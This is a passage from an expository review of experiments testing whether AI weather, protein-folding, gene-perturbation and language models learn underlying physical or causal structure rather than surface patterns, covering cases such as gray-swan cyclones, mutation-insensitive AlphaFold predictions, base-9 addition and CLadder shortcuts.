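| A region of low pressure with no wind | Air flows inwards, then turns with the Earth's rotation until it circles the low | Inward wind after 1 hour, nearly circling after 6 |
| A low over the subtropical Atlantic | Strong lows can become hurricanes if the air is moist | Hurricanes only from lows deeper than about 5 hPa, and none in dry air |

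The effects of each disturbance spread outwards gradually, although Hakim and Masanam had expected them to reach the whole globe at once because nothing in training prevented this. The windless low-pressure system was an especially hard test, because outside the tropics real lows rarely occur without wind around them. The dry hurricane test is less informative, since the network could have learned that hurricanes don't occur in dry air even if it doesn't represent the heat that condensing water releases.

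The researchers compared the results with published studies and did not run a physics-based model from the same starting states. Their experiments are good evidence that Pangu-Weather responds in the right way, but not that its responses are the right size.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

None of those experiments required a storm stronger than any in the network's training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested that case in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). A gray swan is an extreme event that is possible but missing from the record. The researchers trained one version of the AI weather model FourCastNet on all the data, one on data without cyclones of Category 3 or above, and others on data that lacked these cyclones in only one ocean basin. They then tested the versions on Category 5 cyclones, the strongest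 kind.

All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so an ordinary held-out score would not have distinguished them. But the version trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast Category 5 cyclones accurately. The versions trained without strong cyclones from one basin still had some skill in that basin.

FourCastNet therefore failed to extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones, but it could apply what it had learned about strong storms in one ocean to another. The input shows where a storm is, so the network could have learned a separate rule for each ocean. Instead, it seems to have treated similar storms alike wherever they occurred, as a model that has learned the state of the atmosphere should.

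Transfer also explains some forecasts that look like extrapolation. In 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the regional maximum in the training data. According to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), Sun and colleagues found that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast this rain up to eight days ahead. They attribute this to "translocation", meaning that the training data included similar events in other regions.

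Rare events can also be unusual in ways other than strength. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better overall than physics-based models, but did poorly on the few that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

There are too few observations of the rarest events to check a model's predictions of them. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, avoided this problem by treating a simple physics-based climate model, PlaSim, as the real world. They trained a network on 100 years of PlaSim's weather, then used both to simulate 50,000 summers. The network's heat wave frequencies were wrong, even for heat waves that occur about once a decade. Its frequency for a once-in-2,000-years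 heat wave in France matched PlaSim's, but only because the two models' frequency curves happened to cross there.

The network was still useful for short forecasts. Lancelin and colleagues ran 400 PlaSim simulations and used the network to predict which were heading towards a heat wave. They copied those simulations, stopped some of the others, and corrected the final probabilities for this selection. This gave accurate frequencies for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary simulations gave reliable frequencies only for heat waves up to about as rare as once in 50 years.

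In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to search for unseen storms. They made small changes to the starting conditions for Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until the forecast storm turned west as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The forecast storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Such a search could find a flaw in the model as easily as a real danger, so a storm like this should be checked with an independent model.

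### Which models forecast records better?

In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that physics-based forecasts were better than AI forecasts when weather broke records. Several studies later that year reached the opposite conclusion, and much of the disagreement is about how to score the forecasts.

Suppose each of 100 days has a 10 per cent chance of reaching a record 45°C and is otherwise 35°C. Nobody can tell in advance which days will reach 45°C, and ten do. One model always forecasts 35°C, the most likely temperature. The other simulates one possible outcome each day, so it forecasts 45°C on a random tenth of days.

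| Forecast | Average error on the 10 record days | Average error on all 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Always 35°C | 10°C | 1°C |
| One simulated outcome | 9°C | 1.8°C |

The simulation scores better than the other model on the record days but worse overall, although neither model has any information about which days will be hot. Scoring only the record days ignores the simulation's false alarms.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found a similar pattern in real forecasts. HRES, the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), predicted records much more often than AI models, whose training favours the mean or median outcome. HRES usually did better on scores that considered only the extremes that occurred, as Zhang and colleagues' did, while the AI models did better on scores that penalised false alarms more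 heavily than misses. The two kinds of forecast contained similar amounts of information about what would happen. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used a score designed to measure this information, and AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, ranked first in most settings, even at record-breaking thresholds.

Probabilistic models allow a more direct comparison because they produce many possible outcomes instead of one. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that such models forecast extreme heat on land, including record heat, better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in every region and at every forecast length it studied. *Beyond the record* (2026) found the same for most of the weather variables and forecast lengths it examined.

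*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three probabilistic AI models with a physics-based ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones. The AI models were better at predicting where the cyclones would go. For 2025, 41 cyclones had enough data for this comparison. FGN gave the observed positions a higher probability than the ensemble did for about 90 per cent of them, and GenCast did so for 78 per cent. The advantage was smaller for 2021 to 2023, when an earlier version of GenCast was ahead for 68 per cent of cyclones and FourCastNet 3 for 58 per cent.

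FGN and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds, especially early in the forecast. This may come partly from their training data, ERA5, which also underestimates cyclone winds. But the models did preserve the relationship between wind and pressure in cyclones, where lower central pressure goes with stronger wind. The rank correlation between the two was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's analyses of the actual weather. FGN's training scored each variable at each location separately, so it didn't directly reward getting this relationship right.

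These results are consistent with the FourCastNet experiment. Chalumeau and colleagues chose cyclones that reached hurricane strength, and the training data included many such storms. The record studies used local records, which a model may be able to predict from similar weather elsewhere. Together, these studies show that AI models can give better warnings of many extremes, but not that they can predict a storm stronger than any in their training data.

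### Correcting one variable during a forecast

Temperature and wind are linked. A warm column of air is thicker than a cold one, so differences in temperature create differences in pressure higher up. Away from the equator, these pressure differences and the Earth's rotation largely determine the wind. If someone corrects the temperatures in an inaccurate forecast, a model that has learned these links should partly correct the winds too.

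Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, ran four AI weather models for 60 days. They began replacing each model's temperatures with the true ones every six hours after 30 days, when the forecasts no longer resembled the actual weather. This reduced the average error in the east–west wind by 42 per cent in Prithvi WxC, 39 per cent in Aurora and 18 per cent in FourCastNet V2. GraphCast's wind error at a height of about 5 km fell by about 15 per cent at 40 and 60 degrees north, but rose by 9 to 11 per cent at two latitudes in the tropics.

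Inserting the true winds had a larger effect on temperature. The error fell by 71 per cent in Prithvi WxC, 69 per cent in Aurora, 55 per cent in FourCastNet V2 and 28 per cent in GraphCast.

The result for GraphCast depended on which levels of the atmosphere the researchers corrected. When they replaced the temperatures at all 37 levels, the model became unstable and produced a wind of nearly 1,900 metres per second near the South Pole. Leaving the top 11 levels uncorrected prevented this. The instability may have started at the pole, where GraphCast maps many grid points to a single location, but the researchers couldn't establish the cause.

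It is hard to say how much physics a model needs to pass this test. Temperature and wind match in nearly every state in the training data, so a network could learn to restore the match without learning how one affects the other. A network that fails might have learned how ordinary weather develops but not how to recover from the mismatch immediately after an insertion, when the true temperatures are paired with the wrong winds. That combination is rare or absent in the training data. All the runs also began on the same day in February 2023.

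### The missing butterfly effect

Small errors in a weather forecast grow fastest in small, fast motions, such as those in thunderstorms, and then spread to larger weather systems. The smaller the initial error, the faster it grows at first, so each improvement in the observations extends the forecast by less. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect.

Researchers test for the butterfly effect by running a model many times from almost identical starting points. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that in physics-based models, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In AI models with a 24-hour time step, differences grew at the same moderate rate whatever their initial size.

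They also trained networks to predict the previous day's weather. Friction and mixing erase information, so running a physics-based model backwards makes tiny errors grow rapidly. But a network trained on ERA5 made useful predictions 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future.

To find the cause, the researchers trained 12 networks of the same design on different versions of data from Lorenz 96, a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals made accurate forecasts, but they could also predict the past and lacked the butterfly effect, in which small differences grow rapidly. The network trained on every variable at the shortest interval behaved much more like the true system. It showed the butterfly effect and its backward predictions diverged, but its forecast error was about seven times as large.

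Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. Its 24-hour network made forecasts that were useful for 9.3 days, but small differences grew slowly. When the researchers used only the 1-hour network, small differences grew rapidly, but the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less clear than the one with the toy atmosphere because the 1-hour network has to run 24 times as often, which gives errors more chances to build up, and because it produced more small-scale variation than is physically possible.

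Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that AI models learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without representing the small motions themselves. This would explain why Pangu-Weather can pass Hakim and Masanam's tests but fail the butterfly effect test. Their tests involved large patterns visible in ERA5, while the butterfly effect depends on motions that are mostly too small or fast to appear there. The tests also used different networks. The windless-low test used the 1-, 3- and 6-hour networks, while the butterfly effect is most clearly missing from the 24-hour network.

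The lack of a butterfly effect seems to help with forecasting next week's weather. But it could be a serious problem for estimating how uncertain a forecast is, or for simulating a changed climate in which small motions have different average effects.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, ran four probabilistic models from one day in June 2021. Errors spread to larger scales in all four, as they should. The researchers conclude that the models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors, but their experiment could show this clearly only for NeuralGCM. In the other three, differences at scales of about 400 km were already as large at the first step as they normally become, so they could not grow further.

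The same study found a clearer failure in how energy moves between scales. In the physics-based model, energy moved over time from small-scale motions to larger ones. NeuralGCM, which combines a neural network with physical equations, reproduced this transfer but had too little small-scale energy overall. The three purely data-driven models had realistic amounts of energy at each scale but did not reproduce the transfer. A test of these amounts alone would have ranked the data-driven models above NeuralGCM.

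### Removing a protein's binding site

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Many drugs work by binding to a pocket in a protein. AlphaFold 3 and similar "co-folding" models predict the shape of a protein together with the position of a small molecule bound to it. In one standard test, AlphaFold 3 put the molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position more than 93 per cent of the time when researchers told it where the pocket was, compared with about 60 per cent for a physics-based program. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.)

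Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four co-folding models on CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Eleven of CDK2's amino acids touch the ATP. The researchers first changed all eleven to glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed the chemical groups that hold the ATP in place. They then changed them to phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket where ATP binds, and finally to amino acids with very different properties from the originals. They ran physics-based simulations to estimate what would really happen.

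| Change to the 11 amino acids | Probability that ATP is bound, in simulation | Where the four models put the ATP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | In the pocket |
| All to glycine | 0.42 | In the pocket, in much the same pose |
| All to phenylalanine | 0.00 | Two entirely in the pocket, two shifted but still near it |
| All to dissimilar amino acids | 0.00 | In the pocket |

The glycine result isn't strong evidence against the models. In the simulation, ATP still spent 42 per cent of the time in the altered pocket, because it could touch the protein's backbone and nothing blocked its way. The other two changes are much better tests, because ATP had no chance of binding in those simulations. Several of the predictions also had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

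CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, so the models might have memorised this pair. The researchers therefore repeated the test on MEK1, a protein that was not in the training data, bound to a drug-like molecule. Three of the models again kept the molecule in almost the same position after every change. The fourth had failed to place it correctly even in the unaltered protein. The researchers also tested AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. It kept the same position in more than half of the complexes it had originally predicted correctly, whichever change they made.

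Changing the small molecule produced more varied results. Glucose binds to another protein through its five alcohol groups, and Masters and colleagues blocked these one at a time. In simulation, the probability of binding was 0.91 with no groups blocked, 0.81 with one blocked and 0.06 with two. One model, Chai-1, moved the glucose out of the pocket as soon as the first group was blocked. The researchers describe this as the expected response, but according to their own simulation it came too early. AlphaFold 3 barely moved the glucose at first, then gradually moved it further away, which is closer to the simulation.

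The task also makes failure more likely. A co-folding model has to put the molecule somewhere, and it learned from structures in which the molecule had bound. It can only signal that the molecule doesn't bind by giving a low confidence score. Yet even among AlphaFold 3's high-confidence predictions, 42 to 52 per cent still had the molecule in its original position after the pocket had been disrupted.

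### Mutating the whole protein

Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, made disruptive changes, mostly near the middle of the chain, to 200 proteins. They compared the prediction for each altered protein with AlphaFold 3's prediction for the original, using a score where 1 means identical structures and 0.5 or more means the same overall fold. For single-chain proteins, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same fold on average even with 40 per cent of the amino acids changed. This was equally true of proteins with and without close relatives in its training data.

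ESMFold, which predicts the fold from the protein's own sequence, was more sensitive to the mutations. With 40 per cent of one protein changed, AlphaFold 3's prediction scored 0.75 and ESMFold's scored 0.29. Nobody made the mutated proteins and measured their shapes, so these scores don't show that ESMFold was right. Most of the proteins would probably lose their fold after such damage, but we don't know how many would keep it.

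AlphaFold 3 also takes in an alignment, a list of related sequences, mostly from other organisms. After a mutation, these relatives are still the closest matches, so most of the model's input doesn't change. Feldman and Skolnick (2026), in *AlphaInterp*, examined AlphaFold 3's internal activity to see how it uses these sequences. As they mutated more of a protein, both the activity and the predicted structure stayed close to the original, then changed sharply between 40 and 70 per cent mutation. The model's insensitivity to mutations therefore arises before the final stage, which produces the coordinates.

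When the researchers removed the alignment, the average score against the true structures fell from 0.94 to 0.54, even without mutations. Without it, mutating just 10 per cent of a protein noticeably changed the model's internal activity. But accuracy held up until the researchers had removed more than 99 per cent of the alignment, which left about 47 sequences on average. Ten randomly chosen relatives helped a great deal, while ten very similar sequences hardly helped. Sequences from unrelated proteins were no better than none, so the model was using real evolutionary information.

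They also used activation patching, copying internal activity from a very well predicted protein into the runs for poorly predicted ones. The model became much more certain about the distances between amino acids, even though the proteins were unrelated. This shows that the copied activity controls the model's certainty, but it doesn't show how the model predicts the fold.

These findings suggest that AlphaFold 3 relies heavily on the fact that related proteins usually have the same fold. This pattern holds in nature because evolution tends to remove variants that don't fold properly. It fails when researchers choose mutations to destroy the fold, because evolution has not filtered those variants. The model could hardly have learned about such failures from its training data, which consist almost entirely of stable, natural proteins.

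Some natural proteins provide a fairer test, because experiments have shown that they or close relatives take different folds. Feldman and Skolnick tested AlphaFold 3 on 46 pairs of proteins that have similar sequences but contain regions that fold differently. It predicted nearly the same shape for these regions in both proteins, with an average difference of only 2.0 ångströms. Its confidence score was slightly lower for these regions than for the rest of the protein (77 versus 82 out of 100), which gave some sign that they were unusual, but the model didn't predict the second fold.

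### Predicting the effects of untried gene changes

Biologists can switch a gene off, or make it more active, and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. They can't test every combination of genes, so they would like a model to predict the rest. In 2023, *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* reported that its model predicted these changes better than the alternatives it tested, including for genes that nobody had altered in the training data. One alternative assumed that altering a gene had no effect on the others, and another spread the effect through an estimated network of genes.

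Later studies used stronger baselines. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep-learning models, including five foundation models, which learn from large collections of cells before being adapted to a task. None beat the simple baselines at predicting the effects of altering one or two genes. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) independently reported a similar result.

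*PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* gives the formula for one of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' baselines:

predicted activity = G W Pᵀ + b.

Each row of G is a short list of numbers describing a gene whose activity the model predicts, and each row of P describes an altered gene. The fitted weights W determine how the two descriptions combine, and b is a baseline level of activity. The model can predict the effect of altering a gene that nobody has altered, as long as it has a description of that gene.

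*Systema* used even simpler baselines. When one gene was altered, the baseline predicted the average activity across all the altered cells in the training data, whichever gene it was. When two genes were altered, it averaged the results of altering each one separately. If a gene's activity was 6 after one change and 10 after the other, the prediction for both together was 8. Across ten datasets, these baselines did about as well as GEARS and two other established models.

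A baseline that ignores which gene was altered can do well because cells respond to many changes in similar ways. Suppose altering any gene raises the activity of the same 95 stress-related genes by 10 units, and altering gene A also raises five others by 10 units. When gene A is altered, a model that predicts only the common response will account for 95 per cent of the total squared change, but it will miss the other five genes, which may be the ones a biologist cares about.

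The choice of score therefore matters as much here as it does for record-breaking weather. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that many benchmarks favour linear baselines, while foundation models do better on measures used in some newer ones. It concludes that "the jury is still out" and recommends choosing measures to suit the intended use. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports that simple methods also did well, on four datasets, at the related task of predicting how new groups of cells will respond to a known stimulus.

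The training data may explain part of the foundation models' difficulty. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* describes two of them, Geneformer and scGPT, as based on data from unaltered cells. To predict the effect of switching off a gene, researchers sometimes set that gene's activity to zero in the model's input. But because the models learned associations rather than the effects of interventions, this may only show what cells without that activity usually look like. For example, if a gene is normally active only in liver cells, a cell in which it is silent is probably not a liver cell, but switching the gene off in a liver cell doesn't turn it into a skin cell. Fine-tuning on experiments that alter genes should help, but those experiments cover only some genes, and the effects of altering the others may be quite different.

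## Can questions about altered worlds show that a language model reasons from structure?

Unlike models trained only on unaltered cells, language models learn from text that includes the results of experiments. If you ask one what happens to the air temperature as a balloon rises, the answer will probably be that the temperature falls. The model may have worked this out, or its training text may have stated that air is colder higher up. To tell which, researchers need questions whose answers nobody has written down.

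### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that language models recite causal knowledge. Their argument has five steps:

1. Passive observations can't settle causal questions without causal assumptions, as the causal hierarchy theorem shows.
2. A language model learns from a fixed collection of text and doesn't specify equations for how causes produce their effects.
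3. Language models still answer some causal questions correctly.
4. The text states causal facts that people discovered in other ways, such as by experiment.
5. A model that answers a causal question correctly is therefore repeating such facts.

Zečević and colleagues call the fourth step a "loop hole" in the theorem. Given suitable assumptions, someone could work out from measurements in many places that altitude affects temperature, but Wikipedia states this directly. A model can learn which causal statements go together in text the same way it learns any other correlation. It will also learn false statements, which would explain why it is right about some causal questions and wrong about others. Zečević and colleagues present the last step as a conjecture, and their experiments with the models of the time gave it some support.

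The fourth step limits what the first can prove. The theorem is about data on the variables themselves, such as readings of altitude and temperature. A sentence about what happens under an intervention is information about interventions, so a model can learn from it without contradicting the theorem. Zečević and colleagues accept this, and say that where a fact came from doesn't matter for answering a causal question. They doubt that reading a fact amounts to understanding it, and they associate understanding with learning from measurements. But by that standard, people don't understand most of the causal facts they know either.

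The fifth step doesn't follow from the others, because a model might combine the facts it has read. It could learn that air is colder at high altitude and that cold reduces a battery's capacity, then predict that a drone will fly for less time on a mountain, even if it had read nothing about drones on mountains. A model that only recites should fail when the answer depends on a new combination of facts or an unfamiliar rule.

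### Addition in base 9

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested this by changing the rules of 11 tasks that language models did well on. The changes altered the answers but not the method of solving each task. For example, models had to add two-digit numbers in bases other than 10.

Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8, and a column that adds up to 9 becomes 0 with 1 to carry. To add 27 and 62:

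- 7 + 2 is nine, so write 0 and carry 1;
- 2 + 6 + 1 is nine, so write 0 and carry 1;
- the answer is 100.

A model that used ordinary addition would answer 89, which isn't a possible number in base 9. Other sums are less informative. For example, 12 + 34 is 46 in both bases, so a model that ignored the instruction would still get it right.

A model might also fail because it doesn't know what "base 9" means. To check this, the researchers asked it for the number after a given one (in base 9, 20 comes after 18). The table shows GPT-4's accuracy when they told it to think step by step about the sums.

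| Base | Next number | Addition, no worked examples | Addition, 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91.0% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

Without worked examples, GPT-4 added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. This suggests that it relied partly on having seen similar sums. With 16 examples, its accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6 to 88.4 per cent. The examples cover only a tiny fraction of the possible sums, so this improvement can't have come from memorising answers. GPT-4 could usually add in base 9 but often didn't without examples, so the gap was more in performance than in competence.

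Scores fell on other tasks too. GPT-4's accuracy at working out what short Python programs do fell from 73.5 to 24.8 per cent when the researchers told it to number list items from 1 instead of 0. On logic problems, it fell from 98.8 to 82.7 per cent when they rewrote the premises to contradict common sense. Most scores were still better than guessing, and models that did better on the usual tasks generally did better on the altered ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They also point out that the altered tasks may be harder. For example, a musician asked for a melody in an unusual key may recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes an extra step.

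These scores come from a version of GPT-4 released in March 2023. Newer models learn to write out long reasoning before they answer. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) tested some small models of this kind on sums from Wu and colleagues' template, such as 66 + 50 in base 7, which equals 146. In the published working, the model adds 6 and 5 to get 11, then divides by 7 to get 1 with a remainder of 4, as a person would. A model that does this isn't reciting a stored sum, though it may have learned the method from text, as people also do.

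Models can make arithmetic mistakes even when they write out the steps. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that frontier models made more mistakes in addition as the numbers got longer. A wrong answer to a long sum in base 9 is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't understand base 9, unless the model can add equally long numbers in base 10.

### Being right every time

A model that uses a general rule should still be able to apply it when the details of a question change. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested this on 18 recent models using 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in 136 groups of four. The questions in each group test the same skill, such as counting objects in a picture, but differ in details such as names or layout.

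The five best models gave the right answer 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. The researchers also used six answers to each question to estimate how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times in a row. The five best models averaged 86 per cent on this measure, from 80.5 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

A model with an independent 97 per cent chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 right only 61 per cent of the time. The best models did much better because their errors were concentrated on a few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8 per cent of single tries and would get 97.5 per cent of questions right four times in a row, so it nearly always got a question right every time or wrong every time.

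Those few questions were mostly in different groups. For the 12 best models, 61 to 85 per cent of the groups with any errors had only one wrong answer out of four. A model that lacked the skill would probably fail several questions in a group, so these models seem to have the skill but fail to apply it in particular cases. Some questions may just be harder, since 15 of the 18 models failed the same one in a group about spatial reasoning.

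The exam gives only indirect evidence about whether models reason from structure. About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and only eight questions test causal or counterfactual reasoning. In about 8 per cent of the wrong answers, a model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle after the researchers had changed a key condition. This kind of failure, which Wu and colleagues were looking for, made up less than 1 per cent of all answers on the exam, but some questions, such as one about the number of mugs in a photograph, have no familiar version that a model could answer instead.

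The scores also don't measure how reliable models are on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual human raters made mistakes too, getting 90.8 per cent right when they tried one question from each group.

### CLadder

A more direct way to test causal reasoning is to invent a causal system and ask about it. CLadder, a program released in 2023, writes such questions. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each question starts with a causal graph of variables that can take two values, and a question type from one of Pearl's three levels. The program calculates the answer, then uses a template to put the question into English. It can always write new questions, so a model can't have memorised them all.

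*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) used a program to generate 9,866 new yes-or-no questions. GPT-3.5 got 55.5 per cent right, little better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 got 94.7 per cent right when it could reason before answering. But the researchers also found shortcuts in how the program writes questions.

Many CLadder questions about a treatment's average effect begin by giving the outcome rates with and without the treatment. Comparing these rates nearly always gives the right answer. It would give the wrong answer for the drug that doctors mostly gave to severely ill patients, which looked harmful in the overall recovery rates even though it helped. A test with many cases like this would show whether a model adjusts for confounders, but CLadder has few.

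Another type of question is about collider bias, the misleading association that can appear between two variables when researchers select cases by something both variables affect. The right answer is always "no" if the question asks whether one variable affects the other, and always "yes" if it asks whether the variable has no effect on the other.

Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, on features such as the question's length, a few of its numbers and whether it contained certain words. The table compares its accuracy with GPT-5.5's.

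| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 without reasoning | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% |

The researchers think strong models most likely learned these shortcuts from published CLadder questions. Four open models that had probably seen few, if any, of these questions scored between 52 and 64 per cent. All four scored above 80 per cent after training on 2,000 of the questions.

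This explanation is plausible for the first two types of question in the table, where the random forest did about as well as GPT-5.5 or better. It is much less convincing for deterministic counterfactuals, where fixed rules determine what happens. The random forest was no better than guessing on these, so its shortcuts can't explain GPT-5.5's score of 94 per cent. GPT-5.5 might have found subtler patterns, but it scored 24 points higher with reasoning than without, which suggests it was working out at least some of the answers.

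Clarke and colleagues also removed the background conditions and the description of the causal graph from the questions. The accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. A model can therefore score well without being told the graph, though it may still be reasoning from causal structure. For example, if a question gives separate recovery rates for severe and mild cases, a good reasoner could guess that severity is a confounder. When the researchers removed numbers needed for the calculation, accuracy stayed 11 to 21 points above chance, which is harder to explain as good reasoning. GPT-5.2 was also very sensitive to wording. On one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed its answers from always right to almost always wrong.

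Finally, Clarke and colleagues tried a separate set of counterfactual questions, CounterBench. Every commercial language model they tested scored between 48.6 and 52.2 per cent, where guessing would give 50. They take this as evidence that success on CLadder doesn't generalise. However, *CounterBench* (2025), which introduced the questions, reports that GPT-4o, a much older model, averaged 89.8 per cent when it followed the paper's method of reasoning. The low scores may therefore come partly from how Clarke and colleagues asked the questions. The random forest scored 79.1 per cent on CounterBench, so the language models apparently weren't using the same shortcuts.

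A high overall score on CLadder is therefore not enough to tell whether a model is reasoning causally or using shortcuts. Scores on the types of question where simple baselines fail are more informative. Clarke and colleagues recommend always comparing language models with a simple model trained on the same public questions, or keeping the program that generates the questions secret.

### Inferring what the question leaves out

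Addition in base 9 is not a counterfactual in Pearl's sense, because there are no hidden background factors to infer. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that many tests described as counterfactual also leave out abduction, the step of inferring those factors from what happened. A model then only has to apply the stated rules to a new input.

Their own test uses short computer programs with a hidden number. In one of them, the computer picks a whole number *r* from 2 to 8, and the user supplies *x*:

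- if *x* is more than 15 and *r* is less than 5, the result is *x* + *r*;
- if *x* is more than 15 and *r* is 5 or more, the result is *r* × *x*;
- if *x* is 15 or less, the result is *r* − *x*.

Suppose *x* was 20 and the result was 23. What would the result have been if *x* had been 10? Multiplying 20 by 5 or more would give at least 100, so the computer must have added, and *r* was 3. With *x* = 10, the result would have been 3 − 10 = −7. If the question included the value of *r*, there would be no need to work it out from the first result.

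Vashishtha and colleagues asked each question twice, once with the number given and once with it hidden. Hiding the number reduced accuracy by 25 to 40 per cent for strong models of the time, such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Both versions used the same program and the same change to *x*, so comparing them isolates the effect of hiding the number better than comparing different tasks would. But hiding the number also makes the calculation longer. In some programs, more than one hidden number could have produced the result, and a model had to list every possible answer to be fully correct.

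The researchers then trained small models on programs with simple "if" rules, like the one above. They trained one version to imitate a stronger model's reasoning and another by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for correct answers. The table shows how often a model with 7 billion parameters was fully correct.

| Programs in the test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
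|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 13.9% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
| Several hidden numbers | 17.9% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| "While" loops | 3.3% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

Both methods seem to have taught the model to handle hidden numbers in the kind of program used in training. On the other programs, imitation helped little or not at all, while reinforcement learning roughly doubled the scores and also improved performance on word problems with a hidden cost. This is evidence that reinforcement learning taught the model a more general strategy. The model trained this way still failed on most programs with loops, often because it chose the right approach but then miscalculated.

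*Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) studies the same ability in small transformers trained from scratch on numbers, which rules out recall from text. Each prompt lists pairs of numbers (*x*, *y*) that follow a common rule plus noise. It then gives a new value of *x* for one of the pairs, and the network has to predict what *y* would have been.

The calculation is the same as for the pupil's mark. If *y* is about 2*x* and the prompt points to the pair (3, 6.3), the noise is 0.3, so the answer for *x* = 5 is 10.3 rather than 10.

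The trained networks learned to carry the noise over. This shows that a transformer can learn to answer individual counterfactuals from examples in its prompt, at least when the noise adds to the outcome in a fixed way. It doesn't show that language models learn to do so from ordinary text, because these networks were trained on exactly this task. How the networks work also can't be determined from their answers, since a network could get 10.3 without calculating the noise, by starting from 6.3 and adding 2 for each unit that *x* increases.

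### Letting the model run experiments

Nearly all of these tests state the rules in the question. Working out the rules from examples is harder. *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic and gave models examples of the results. The models had a limited ability to infer the new rules and often failed. Training a small model on eight altered rules didn't teach it to work out a ninth, unless the ninth was exceptionally simple.

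Examples chosen by someone else may not be enough to identify a rule. Suppose the attraction between two objects in a simulated world is proportional to 1/*r*ⁿ, where *r* is the distance between them. If every example has *r* = 1, the force is the same whatever *n* is. Doubling the distance would cut the force to a quarter if *n* is 2, as in Newton's law, and to an eighth if *n* is 3. To find *n*, a model that can choose its own experiments has to measure the force at another distance.

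Several tests now let models experiment in unfamiliar environments. In NewtonBench (2025), models run experiments in simulations with altered physical laws to find those laws. ARC-AGI-3 uses games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In WorldTest (2025), a model first explores an environment without a set goal, then faces new tasks in a related one.

Such tests also avoid the first premise of the causal parrots argument, because the model no longer has to rely on passive observations. In the two worlds with coins, for example, a model that could set *X* would soon find out whether *X* affects *Y*. If *X* had no effect, *Y* would match it seven times in a row less than 1 per cent of the time.

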